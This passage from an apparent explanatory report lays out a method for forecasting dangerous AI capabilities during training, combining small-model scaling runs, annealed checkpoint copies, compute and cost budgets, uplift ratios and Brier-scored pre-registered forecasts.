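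Tests of a model alone still leave open how much it would help a person cause harm. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring this as an uplift ratio:

uplift = performance with the model / performance without it

A ratio of 5 means people do five times as well with the model's help as with ordinary tools such as web search. These experiments can take months, so the team suggests predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, using a regression fitted to older models. They would run new human trials only as spot checks and when the prediction exceeds a set limit. The regression is another cross-model trend, and applying it to a checkpoint would also raise the problems of format and annealing, because a checkpoint that can't yet hold a conversation may provide little help until someone fine-tunes it.

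### Combining the two kinds of evidence

A developer can combine cross-model comparison with within-run tracking by training smaller models with the large model's recipe and saving checkpoints throughout. The checkpoints' scores let the developer estimate the effects of model size and number of training tokens separately. Repeating the smallest runs with different seeds shows how much both the scores and when capabilities appear in training vary by chance.

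Once the large run begins, she makes annealed copies of its checkpoints at planned intervals, fine-tunes the copies and tests them for the hazard. The first few results show whether the large model is ahead of or behind the forecast from the small ones, so she can correct the forecast before the next test.

Shorter intervals between copies cost more. If annealing a copy takes a fraction a of the compute used up to that point, the copies made before the end of the run cost at most:

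a × (1/k + 1/k² + 1/k³ + …) = a / (k − 1)

This is a share of the large run's compute, not counting the final annealing that the finished model needs anyway.

| Interval between copies | Largest untested share | Cost with 10% annealing | Cost with 5% annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 75% | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| Twofold | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| 1.5-fold | 33% | 20% | 10% |
| 1.25-fold | 20% | 40% | 20% |

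She could save compute by using long intervals at first and shorter ones once a score or a precursor begins to rise. She could fill the gaps by testing ordinary checkpoints without annealing them.

The next table gives a rough budget for the whole design, assuming every small model trains on as many tokens as the large one.

| Part of the design | Share of the large run's compute |
|---|---|
| Five seeds at 1% of the large model's size | 5% |
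| Three seeds at 3% | 9% |
| One run at 10% | 10% |
| Annealed copies at every doubling, with 10% annealing | 10% |
| Fine-tuning for elicitation | 2% |
| Total | 36% |

The fine-tuning figure comes from *No Second Run*, which fine-tuned 23 checkpoints on about 227 billion tokens in total, or 1.9% of the pretraining tokens. For the 32B OLMo 3 model, which cost about $2.75 million to train, the whole design would add roughly $1 million. Leaving out the largest of the small models and using 5% annealing would reduce the total to 21%. Many developers already train small models to choose their data and settings, so part of this expense is not new.

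Running the tests is cheap by comparison. A GPT-6.2 Astra attempt on Zero Energy cost AISI a median of $168, so 12 attempts on one annealed copy would cost about $2,000. Building a realistic range and checking the results takes far more work, but the developer can reuse the range for every copy.

Before each test, the developer should record her forecast, with a probability for each important result and the action she will take if it occurs. Otherwise she could explain almost any score afterwards as what the trend implied. One way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score:

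Brier score = (probability given − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Suppose the finished-model trend gives a 20% chance that the next copy will solve the range, and the combined design gives 70%. If the copy succeeds, the trend scores 0.64 and the combined design 0.09. A single result could be luck, but the average score over many forecasts would show which method to trust more.

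In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list a shortage of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AI forecasting. They also call for monitoring that can detect sudden changes instead of only extending trends. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that national AI safety institutes keep confidential registers of research plans for human uplift studies. These registers could also hold forecasts about training runs, which would let outsiders check the forecasts later without revealing sensitive results early.

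Researchers have tried most parts of this design separately, but not the whole design on a dangerous capability. The small models may all fail a realistic cyberattack. The developer would then have to forecast from easier steps and assume that success at those steps leads to success at the whole attack. Estimates of chance variation would still come from small models, because repeating a frontier run is too expensive. The budget also leaves out reinforcement learning. A few billion tokens of fine-tuning may not bring out abilities that a long reinforcement-learning run would, and giving every copy such a run could cost more than all the other parts together. Researchers don't yet know how short that run could be and still reveal what the full one would produce.
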